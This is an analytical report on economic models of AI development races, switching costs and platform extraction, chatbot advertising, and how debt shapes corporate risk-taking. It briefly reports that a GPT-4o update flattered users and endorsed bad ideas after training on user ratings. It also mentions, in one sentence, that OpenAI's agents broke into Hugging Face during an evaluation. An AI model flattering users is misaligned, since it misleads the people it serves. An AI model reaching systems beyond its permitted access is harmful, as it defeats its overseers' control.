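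Liability restores the incentive to wait because only the player that deploys has to pay it. Tan finds that it has to reach 2D, since an unsafe deployment causes each of the two players a loss of D. In the example, a liability of 2,000 raises the smallest prize that triggers deployment from 25 to 525, at which point the prize covers both players' expected losses. A liability of 500 raises it only to 150. Sharing the prize would also work, but the loser would have to receive about 48% of it.

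After a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue, so Tan proposes that developers post collateral beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. But under the formula, a player pays only when its AI turns out to be unsafe, so 2D isn't exactly the right amount for this scheme. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin and considers the rule most useful for disasters that society would survive. Even 2D covers only the two racers' losses. By the same reasoning, the amount would be 5D for five developers, and much higher if it included the losses of everyone outside the race.

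### When holding back reduces the danger

Tan's result assumes that if one player holds back, the other immediately deploys something equally dangerous. If holding back gained time for safety research, the cost of catastrophe (D) would no longer cancel out. Tan acknowledges that a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches the opposite conclusion, that players can cooperate when the cost of catastrophe exceeds the first-mover advantage. He attributes the difference to timing, since RAND's players choose before the race begins and his are already in it.

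*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that danger can restrain even a race that is already under way. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible. Suppose that a firm's profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster if it races than if it keeps pace with safety research, and 4 points slower if its rival races. If the risk of disaster during a race is below about 6% a year, lasting restraint is impossible. Between 6% and 10%, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 10%, an all-out race can't last.

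These limits are higher when a firm earns more from improving its models, so a more lucrative technology makes racing more likely. But firms that care more about the future are more willing to hold back, the opposite of what happens in Choi and colleagues' example when δ rises. The results differ because a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model destroys the future market, while a firm that waits in Choi and colleagues' model loses only part of its share.

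Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. If a rival learns of a model only when it goes on sale, the firm that built it can gain a lead before the rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint then lasts only if this delay is short enough.

These models all have two players, but more than two companies develop frontier AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several developers that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds, so each has a stronger reason to hurry when there are more developers. In an illustrative scenario with three developers, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that limits every competitor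 at once, the same progress would take 69 months. If only one developer slows to that pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the safety benefit.

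## Splitting resources between speed and safety

A developer can take too much risk long before it has anything to release, because it must divide its researchers and computers between making the next model more capable and making it safer. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formally modeled this trade-off as a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and many later models of AI competition build on their work.

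### How a lead pays for safety

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

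Suppose that two teams can see each other's capabilities and that each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. One has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5. The weaker team drops all its precautions, since it considers a disaster no worse than losing, and scores 0.5. The stronger team can then choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If its lead were 0.6, the chance would be 40%.

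Adding teams shrinks the typical lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is 1/3 when two teams compete and 1/6 when five do, so the average risk rises from 67% to 83%. If capabilities vary twice as widely, the risk with two teams is only 42%, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

### More firms sharing the same resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety lower the risk of catastrophe but delay AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

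Their critical market size is the number of firms above which firms race at an expected loss. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

A small example has the same pattern. AGI is worth 100 to the first firm to build it, and a disaster costs every firm 100, whoever causes it. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster equals the share of its resources the winner spent on speed. Firms discount the future at 10% a year, and the industry would take a year on average to reach AGI if it spent all its resources on speed. A single firm that owns all the resources accepts a 14% risk of disaster. The risk is 22% if two firms split the resources equally and 27% if five do.

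In the next table, each firm has its own stock of resources, so adding a firm also adds resources. A firm that spent everything on speed would take an average of ten years to reach AGI with a small stock and one year with a large one.

| Number of firms | Risk with a small stock each | Risk with a large stock each | Expected payoff per firm when AGI arrives (large stock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 14.5% | 71 |
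| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 18 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | −14 |

The critical size is three. With five firms, each expects to lose 14, but a firm that quit while the others continued would expect to lose 28, because it would face the same danger with no chance of winning the prize.

Extra resources make firms safer when there are only one or two of them, but more dangerous when there are five. Firms that expect to gain from AGI spend on speed partly because they are impatient for it. If they have plenty of resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so they can spend more on safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI have a reason to go slowly, because delay postpones the loss. But when every firm has plenty of resources, one firm's slowness postpones AGI very little, so they spend more on speed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find the same reversal at their critical size,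 although more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner.

A more valuable market can improve firms' expected returns while making a disaster more likely. If the prize in the example triples to 300 while a disaster still costs each firm 100, the critical size rises from three to five. With five firms, each then expects to break even instead of taking a loss, but the risk of disaster rises to 37.5%.

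### When more rivals mean less pressure

Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of players in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the model, each player decides how much to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning. But if any player goes beyond a threshold that nobody knows in advance, catastrophe strikes everyone, so everyone's risk depends on the least careful player.

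A player gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful player. It would face the same risk and be less likely to win, so in any equilibrium where players don't randomise, all of them choose the same restrictions. How strict these restrictions can be depends only on the player who values winning most.

In this model, competition becomes dangerous once there are two players, and adding more reduces the danger. With many players, a slight edge is less likely to change who wins. The gain from a small loosening of restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten.

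Polborn limits this result to cases where the prize is fairly small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Under his equilibrium condition, two players are the worst case if the most reckless one values winning less than avoiding catastrophe. If winning is worth ten times as much as avoiding catastrophe, the pressure is greatest with four players. A fast-growing market could therefore raise the number of rivals at which the race is most dangerous.

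The two models reach different results because they make different assumptions about what a new competitor changes. The later model assumes that another firm divides the industry's resources further, while the earlier one assumes that it makes any small advantage less decisive. Neither assumption covers every entrant. A start-up that hires away a rival's researchers fits the later model better, but a new company that raises its own money adds to the industry's resources.

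### The price of a month's delay

For Gan's three developers, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if they race through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months and about 6% if they take 69 months under a common rule. It would be about 4% under a common rule if each developer also gave safety research a quarter of its computing power instead of 5%.

Delay helps in this model because safety research continues while capability research slows. A one-year delay cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous, but with Gan's numbers the benefit is larger.

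Developers that slow down together lose only the interest on their future profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month, so they accept another month of delay if it reduces the total danger by more than 0.25%. For a developer that slows down alone, a month of delay has to reduce the danger by 8.3%, 33 times as much. The requirement rises by 0.5 percentage points because the developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and by another 7.5 because it risks losing the commercial contest.

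Gan then removes each of these two forces from the race in turn.

| Forces left in the race | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted harm | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Uncounted harm only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

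Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction achieved under the common rule. If developers instead start by counting all the harm, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted harm multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts a third of the danger weighs every gain from speed, including a better chance of winning, three times as heavily against the danger as one that counts all of it. Gan reports that the contest accounts for 65% on average, but neither force alone would produce a race this fast.

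These figures describe a scenario rather than a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do it. The model therefore can't show that real developers race this hard. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If it is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed speed, because developers would go faster even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though the surveys didn't ask about a race at full speed.

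The 69-month figure also calls for some caution. The common rule maximises the developers' joint profit without counting their sales during the period or the public's gains from faster progress, so it nearly stops capability research for almost six years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

This race depends on what share of the industry's value goes to the winner and what share each surviving developer keeps regardless, so market growth that enriched winners and losers in the same proportion wouldn't affect it. In the main scenario, half the value goes to the winner. The risk would be 49% if only a quarter did and 81% if three quarters did.

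### One careful developer among racers

If one of Gan's three developers cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If the rivals had not reacted, it would have fallen to 61%. Nearly all the remaining danger comes from the other two developers, which are still competing with each other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer course, because its rivals respond by slowing down too.

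Better safety research has a similar weakness. If it became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the developers in Gan's model would use some of this gain to go faster, spending 61% of their computing power on capabilities, and the risk would fall only to 66%. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise better safety methods while the danger from the industry falls by less than those methods would allow.

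### What rivals know about each other

A developer will hold back more readily if it can see whether its competitors are doing the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that hold back advance together at the pace of safety research. If one gets ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader eventually pauses until its rival or safety research has closed the gap. Racing ahead therefore gives a firm only a temporary lead and raises the risk of disaster.

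Secrecy makes sprinting ahead more attractive to a firm, because its rival reacts later. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. This assumption may understate the danger, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, not while serving customers. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but in one version of their model, a race remains possible even when safety research can keep up with development at nearly its maximum speed.

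Armstrong and colleagues had concluded the opposite about information, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, the weaker team drops its precautions because it sees that it is behind. The results differ because each of Armstrong's teams chooses its safety level once, so it can use what it learns only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so a firm can respond when it sees its rival speed up, and the rival knows this beforehand.

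*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes related work in which public knowledge of capabilities reduces the risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners practically guarantees victory. Gan considers the extreme case, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings to themselves, so part of the incentive to race would remain.

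### When helping the weaker developer backfires

Jensen and colleagues study the effects of making computing power cheaper for developers, for example through a subsidy. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster harms all developers.

The effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on how much harder systems become to make safe as they become more capable. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and cheaper computing power leads it to double its spending on both performance and safety. If safety doesn't get harder as capability grows, the developer's chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 93%. If safety gets harder quickly enough, the same doubling lowers that chance to 86%. Jensen and colleagues find that developers shift their spending when the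 price changes, but when the developers are identical, the shift isn't large enough to reverse this pattern.

When one developer is better than another at turning computing power into performance, the effect of subsidising either one depends on how much harder safety becomes as capability rises. If it becomes much harder, subsidising the weaker developer makes things worse, because the two end up close together and both cut back on safety to stay ahead. Subsidising the stronger developer does less damage because a bigger lead gives it room to be careful, though if the trade-off between safety and capability is severe enough, it is best to subsidise neither. If safety doesn't become much harder, a wide gap is the greater danger because it pushes the weaker developer to cut corners, so subsidising that developer can be the better choice.

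Helping the more careful developer can backfire too. If one developer believes safety is somewhat harder to achieve than its competitor does, moderately subsidising that developer often lowers overall safety. The competitor cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not spend enough extra on safety to make up for that. If the careful developer would suffer more from a disaster, subsidising the reckless one can even be safer. The reckless developer races a little less hard once it has a lead, and its careful competitor doesn't sacrifice much safety to catch up. A company known for caution therefore can't assume that gaining a modest advantage over its competitors always makes the public safer.

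In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer always works, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. This assumes the prize is a fixed size. A company that also earned more from a better AI system would still have reason to spend on performance. Jensen and colleagues tested these results by computing outcomes for many combinations of assumptions, but did not prove them mathematically.

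### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to run a company developing a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 people.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, and tied players shared it. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied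 by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development.

The researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, although they had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful. Participants in all three groups often chose unsafe development. A separate test of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

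The rules of the game may explain part of this. Even in a nine-round game with a 90% maximum risk, a player who chose unsafe just once against an always-safe rival would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. That player would average about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe and sharing the prize. With a 10% maximum, two players who always chose unsafe would average about 61 points each, slightly more than two who always chose safe.

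The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to take more risk is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risk. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant in an otherwise similar analysis that left out the player's opening move. After a player's own unsafe move, a lead was instead estimated to make another unsafe move slightly more likely.

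Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. They caution that each player's moves depend on everything that happened earlier in the game. A rival's unsafe move may partly be a response to the player's own earlier moves, so the results don't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

The experiment supports one assumption behind the models, that some people take less care when a competitor does. It can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe choices didn't endanger the other player or the public, so the experiment leaves out the uncounted harm in Gan's model. The players also had no customers to lose, no regulators and no colleagues to argue with them. The prize stayed at 100 throughout, so the experiment can't show how a company would behave in a growing or shrinking market.

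## Winning users first and raising returns later

In many of these races, companies compete for a large body of customers who will find it hard to leave. *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1995) explains that a firm with locked-in customers can either keep its price low to capture more customers, which economists call investing, or raise the price to profit from those it already has, which they call harvesting. A firm can also harvest without changing its price, by showing more advertising or spending less on the service.

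### When squeezing existing users pays

Suppose a free online service could earn an extra $4 from each existing user by showing more advertising. Existing users are locked in, so they would stay, but the advertising would drive away one in five prospective users, each of whom would have been worth $40. The service would gain $4 per existing user and lose an average of $8 per prospective user, so the change would be profitable only if existing users outnumbered prospective ones by more than two to one.

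| Existing users | Prospective users | Gain from existing users | Loss of prospective users | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | $200 | $800 | −$600 |
| 100 | 100 | $400 | $800 | −$400 |
| 200 | 100 | $800 | $800 | $0 |
| 200 | 20 | $800 | $160 | +$640 |

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, express this balance as a condition for the most profitable price:

∂π/∂p + δ × ∂V/∂σ × ∂σ/∂p = 0.

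Here p is the price, π is current profit, σ is market share, V is the value of all later profits and δ is the weight the firm gives them. The first term is the current profit gained from a slightly higher price. The rest is the later profit lost, because a higher price loses customers and a smaller customer base earns less. The firm therefore sets its price below the level that would maximize current profit. In a fast-growing market an extra customer is usually worth more, so prices tend to be lower. This supports the growth claim for a firm's own customers.

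But slower growth leads a company to harvest only if its customers are locked in. If the extra advertising also drove away more than one in eleven existing users, each worth $40, the company would lose money on it even with no new users left to recruit.

Growth protects existing users only if the firm also has to treat new and existing users alike. If the service could show the extra advertising only to existing users, it would not deter new ones, and the change would be profitable in all four rows of the table. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff". If firms have to charge everyone the same price, they expect a large firm to keep its price high and gradually lose share to smaller rivals, which have fewer locked-in customers to profit from.

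Competition can make advertising more or less worthwhile for the service. If rivals made prospective users choosier, so that the advertising drove away two in five of them, the service would need four existing users for every prospective one before the advertising paid off. If a price war instead cut the value of a new user from $40 to $10, the service would need only one existing user for every two prospective ones.

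Lock-in doesn't always leave customers worse off. Klemperer (1987) finds that the prospect of later profits makes firms compete hard for customers early on, so low prices at the start can make up for higher prices later. Luís Cabral shows that low switching costs can make a market more competitive, and Arie and Grieco's *Who Pays for Switching Costs?* identifies another effect that lowers prices in the short term. Farrell and Klemperer still think that, on balance, switching costs are more likely to raise prices. Either way, a low introductory price doesn't help outsiders whom the product harms.

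### From cooperation to extraction

Chris Dixon's 2018 essay describes platforms that turned against the outside developers who had made them valuable. His examples include Microsoft and the browser maker Netscape, Google and the review site Yelp, and Facebook and the game maker Zynga. Dixon was arguing for blockchain networks, in which his firm invests, and he picked cases that fit his argument, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often.

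The writer Cory Doctorow gave the pattern its popular name, "enshittification", in 2022 and set out its stages in an essay on TikTok the next year. A platform first treats its users well. When they can't easily leave, it makes the service worse for them to please business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Once those businesses depend on the platform too, it takes the value back for itself. In the example above, the service would first sell its users' attention cheaply, then raise the price of advertisements.

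Doctorow assumes that platforms always want to extract more and that four things restrain them: competitors, regulators, technology that lets users leave or modify the service, and employees who refuse to make it worse. He expects trouble whenever these restraints weaken, even in a boom, whereas Dixon expects it when adoption flattens out. Doctorow's account also contradicts the growth claim on competition, because he thinks rivals protect users.

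### Google's "code yellow"

The US government sued Google in 2020 for monopolising internet search, and the Department of Justice published many of the exhibits during the 2023 trial. They include emails in which people at Google argue over whether to invest in winning users or raise returns from them.

On 5 February 2019 Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, announced an internal emergency in an email to colleagues headed *Search revenue code yellow*. Revenue had been weak, and he expected to end the quarter significantly behind. He said this was because searches were growing more slowly than forecast, particularly on desktop computers, because the advertising team was launching its revenue-raising changes slightly later than the year before, and because some advertisers and industries were spending less. The emergency would end once revenue had matched the forecast for at least a week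 and the launches were on track. Darin Fisher forwarded the email to Ben Gomes, the head of Search, and guessed that Microsoft's rival browser, Edge, and the spread of Windows 10 were a significant factor.

The next day Gomes wrote to two colleagues that they were "getting too close to the money". He thought it was right to seek more searches and users, but believed Search was becoming too involved with advertising for the good of the product and the company, which needed to keep its users for the long run. He also mentioned that DuckDuckGo, a small rival search engine, was challenging them on privacy.

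Gomes saw a particular danger in counting searches. A poor first answer makes people search again, and each search is another chance to show advertisements. Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was 'too involved with ads'* quotes him on how Google could raise the number of searches in ways that were bad for users. He testified that he had been discussing things Google would never do. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Dischler asked Google's Chrome team for more searches as soon as possible and asked for "ranking tweaks" that could go out quickly.

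Google spokesman Peter Schottenfels said that the company's unpaid results "are not affected by our ads systems", according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). The emails show pressure from the advertising side and an objection from the head of Search, but they don't prove that Google made its results worse.

The episode fits the growth claim fairly well. Disappointing growth set off the emergency, and at least one manager suspected a competitor was the cause. Google also held about 90% of the search market, which it credits to a better product, so it had many existing users and relatively few to win from rivals. But Dischler complained that growth had missed a forecast, not that searches had fallen, which suggests a company can face this pressure while it is still expanding.

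### Advertising and flattery in chatbots

In June 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that about 97% of consumers who used AI tools did so for free, according to Semafor's *Tech companies are missing revenue as 97% of consumers use AI* (2025). OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. The labeled ads appear below answers on the free and $8-a-month Go plans, but not on the Pro, Business or Enterprise plans, according to PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today's Top AI Platforms*. OpenAI also takes a commission when users buy something inside the chatbot.

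ChatGPT was still growing fast when the advertisements arrived. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) puts its audience at over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion that September. If the roughly 300 million newcomers were the prospective users, existing users outnumbered them three to one, which is enough to make the extra advertising in the worked example profitable. The example's dollar amounts are invented, but it shows how a service can add hundreds of millions of users in seven months and still earn more by showing more ads to the users it already has.

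When OpenAI announced the advertisements, it promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not tune the product to increase the time people spend on it. Anthropic said soon afterwards that it would keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising. Anthropic gave up less by doing this than OpenAI would have, because it earns most of its revenue from businesses.

Trying to please users can also make a chatbot worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter people excessively and endorse bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second post, in May, it said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting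 flattery. Users in trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so this was not harvesting. OpenAI was training the model to give people what they rated highly, and companies have at least as much incentive to do that in a growing market as in a stagnant one. Goldstein and Salib draw the more reassuring lesson that too much training on users' preferences quickly makes a model less useful. But this flattery was blatant enough for users to mock it in public, and people might never complain about a milder version that they enjoyed.

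### What different customers pay for

How a company charges affects what it gains from keeping people talking. Suppose a user sends 300 messages a month, each of which costs the company one cent in computing. A change to the chatbot's manner raises this to 450 without making the chatbot more useful.

| How the company earns money | Monthly profit per user at 300 messages | Monthly profit per user at 450 messages |
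|---|---|---|
| Advertising worth 2 cents a message | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| Flat subscription of $20 | $17.00 | $15.50 |
| Fee of 3 cents a message | $6.00 | $9.00 |

With a flat subscription, the extra conversation only adds cost unless it stops people from cancelling. If it keeps nine in every hundred subscribers who would otherwise have left, the company's profit rises slightly. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to maximise use, but a company still gains when its users become attached. A company that charges by the message also profits from extra use, though the customer sees the bill and can ask what the additional messages achieved.

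*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, looks at how much safety each kind of customer demands. It expects companies that serve consumers to focus on the number of users and how much they use the product, because revenue depends on both. Consumers may worry about a breach that exposes their own data but care less if the product they use adds to cybersecurity risks for everyone. Companies don't always act on the incentive to increase use. OpenAI reportedly planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.

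CNAS expects established businesses to demand more safety, since they have regulators to satisfy and may face lawsuits if an AI system fails. If these businesses become the most lucrative customers, developers could end up competing to make safer models. But a business that wants a safe model may not be able to identify one. Developers publish model cards describing each new model's abilities and risks, but the cards don't follow a common format and are mostly written for technical readers.

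Governments are likely to be even more cautious, and they bear more of the harm from a catastrophe than any other customer. But they can also press a company to remove safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. When a company keeps a model for its own use, no customer can demand safeguards, and CNAS warns that the company may see less need for them. Customer demand therefore offers little protection against the dangers of models that developers use to build newer models.

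CNAS bases these expectations on interviews and desk research, and doesn't measure what customers will pay for safety. The expectations also concern demand for safe products, not how companies raise returns from customers they have already won. A business could insist on a reliable model and still pay more for it every year because it couldn't switch to another.

### Whether the market will tip

Korinek and Vipra (2024) ask in *Concentrating Intelligence* whether AI will follow earlier online platforms, where one or a few survivors earned monopoly profits after years of heavy losses. They identify four forces behind that pattern: economies of scale, network effects, data from users that improves the product, and users' inertia. They consider network effects much weaker in AI, because a ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else joins. But two of the first-mover advantages that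 Choi and colleagues list, rising training costs and the feedback loop from better models to faster research, also push the market towards monopoly.

Goldstein and Salib argue in the *Minnesota Law Review* that AI is not a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They say that training a model is expensive, but not compared with the sales it can bring in. They suppose that GPT-5 cost $1 billion to train, compared with perhaps $5 billion to run ChatGPT for its users and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025.

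Goldstein and Salib's other main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million in 2024 to train V3, a better model. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research, but they reply that OpenAI's does too. They also argue that user data now matters little, because developers improve their models mainly by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check.

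Later events have mostly supported their argument about followers. They estimated that open-weight models take about six months to match the frontier, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the delay at about three months in December 2026. Their argument is weaker against the feedback loop Korinek and Vipra describe, because a leader whose models greatly sped up its own research could lengthen the delay again.

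Goldstein and Salib also claim that competition from followers prevents enshittification, but this doesn't follow from the absence of a monopoly. In Farrell and Klemperer's account, several competing firms can each profit from their own locked-in customers, since lock-in discourages them from trying to win one another's customers. A cheap, equally good rival therefore protects only customers who can switch to it.

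### How easily AI customers can leave

Consumers can open another chatbot in seconds, and Goldstein and Salib think many will happily pay for more than one. Yet OpenAI's early lead in users outlasted its lead in technology. In September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly the best model. Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024, 16 developers had produced a model better than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue. They consider user inertia a serious obstacle for OpenAI's rivals.

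This is only weak evidence of lock-in, because OpenAI had kept improving its models. In blind comparisons, users preferred its best model to Google's about 55% of the time, so most of its customers had no strong reason to leave. A better test is whether they would leave if the service got worse, but GPT-4o's flattery lasted only a few days, which is too short to show this.

Among businesses, the balance between the leading suppliers has shifted quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI therefore went from earning more than twice as much as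 Anthropic to earning considerably less. The two companies count sales through partners differently, which inflates Anthropic's lead.

However, one supplier can overtake another in a fast-growing market without any customers switching. OpenAI's revenue also nearly tripled, and the whole change could have come from new customers or from existing ones adding a second supplier. The figures show that the market was still open to competition, but not how many customers OpenAI lost.

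CNAS expects switching to become hardest for established businesses that have built their routines around a particular application, while start-ups and consumers may switch more easily. If the application's maker can replace one developer's model with another's, customers may be locked in to the application but not to the model it runs on. Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for connecting software to models, which would make it easier to replace one model with another.

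Many of those businesses had not yet become customers. In US Census Bureau surveys that CNAS cited in May 2026, 18% of American businesses used AI for any purpose, so there were more than four prospective business customers for every existing one. In the worked example, a supplier with that ratio would lose money by squeezing its customers. ChatGPT's free users had already passed the point at which squeezing becomes profitable. A developer that serves both groups may therefore treat its business customers well for years after it starts squeezing its consumers.

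## How debts and fixed costs change the risks a company will take

A company with large debts may take a risk that a richer one would refuse, even when both have the same customers, rivals and legal duties. Its owners keep the gains if the risk succeeds, but most of the loss from a failure falls on people the company can't afford to pay.

### Harm that a company can't pay for

Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court awards against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. To that person, the accident is no worse than one costing $30,000. A judgment-proof company will take up activities it ought to avoid. For example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. It may then spend too little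 on running the plant safely.

Shavell's model is about small assets, but debt has a similar effect because it leaves owners with less to lose. Suppose a shortcut saves a company 15 and carries a 10% chance of harm costing 200. The expected harm is 20, so the shortcut is a net loss to society. The company has to pay for as much of the harm as it can, but its owners can lose only their stake, which is what the company owns minus what it owes.

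| Assets | Debts | Owners' stake without the shortcut | Expected stake with the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 22.5 | Takes it |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 103.5 | Takes it |
| 300 | 200 | 100 | 103.5 | Takes it |
| 300 | 0 | 300 | 295 | Refuses it |

If the owners of the company in the top row take the shortcut, they have a 90% chance of ending up with 25 and a 10% chance of ending up with nothing. On average, they gain 12.5, while the lenders and the victims together lose 17.5. The company in the bottom row could pay the whole 200, so its owners refuse the shortcut. With these numbers, owners take the shortcut whenever their stake is below 135. Lenders who expect this can charge more interest or attach conditions to the loan, but the victims usually have no contract with the company.

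The owners also lose later profits if the company goes bankrupt, so those profits count as part of their stake. Suppose the owners in the top row also expect later profits worth 300 today. They would have 310 without the shortcut and 292.5 with it, so they refuse. If slower growth cuts those later profits to 100, they would have 110 without it and 112.5 with it, so they accept. This supports the growth claim for companies with heavy debts. A debt-free company with assets of 300 would refuse the shortcut in either case.

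Insurance doesn't solve this by itself. Shavell's person with $30,000 may not buy any, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for harm that the person would never have had to pay for. If a law required insurance, a fair premium for the shortcut in the example would be 20, more than the shortcut saves, so the indebted company would give up the shortcut. But this works only if the insurer can see the shortcut. Otherwise, Shavell warns, compulsory insurance may make companies more careless, because they would no longer risk even their own assets.

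### Whether companies short of money are less safe

Companies rarely track what they spend on safety, so researchers usually count accidents and injuries instead. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin the year before, so that the cost of those accidents couldn't have lowered the margin. She also controlled for flight length, foreign and Alaskan routes, and industry-wide changes.

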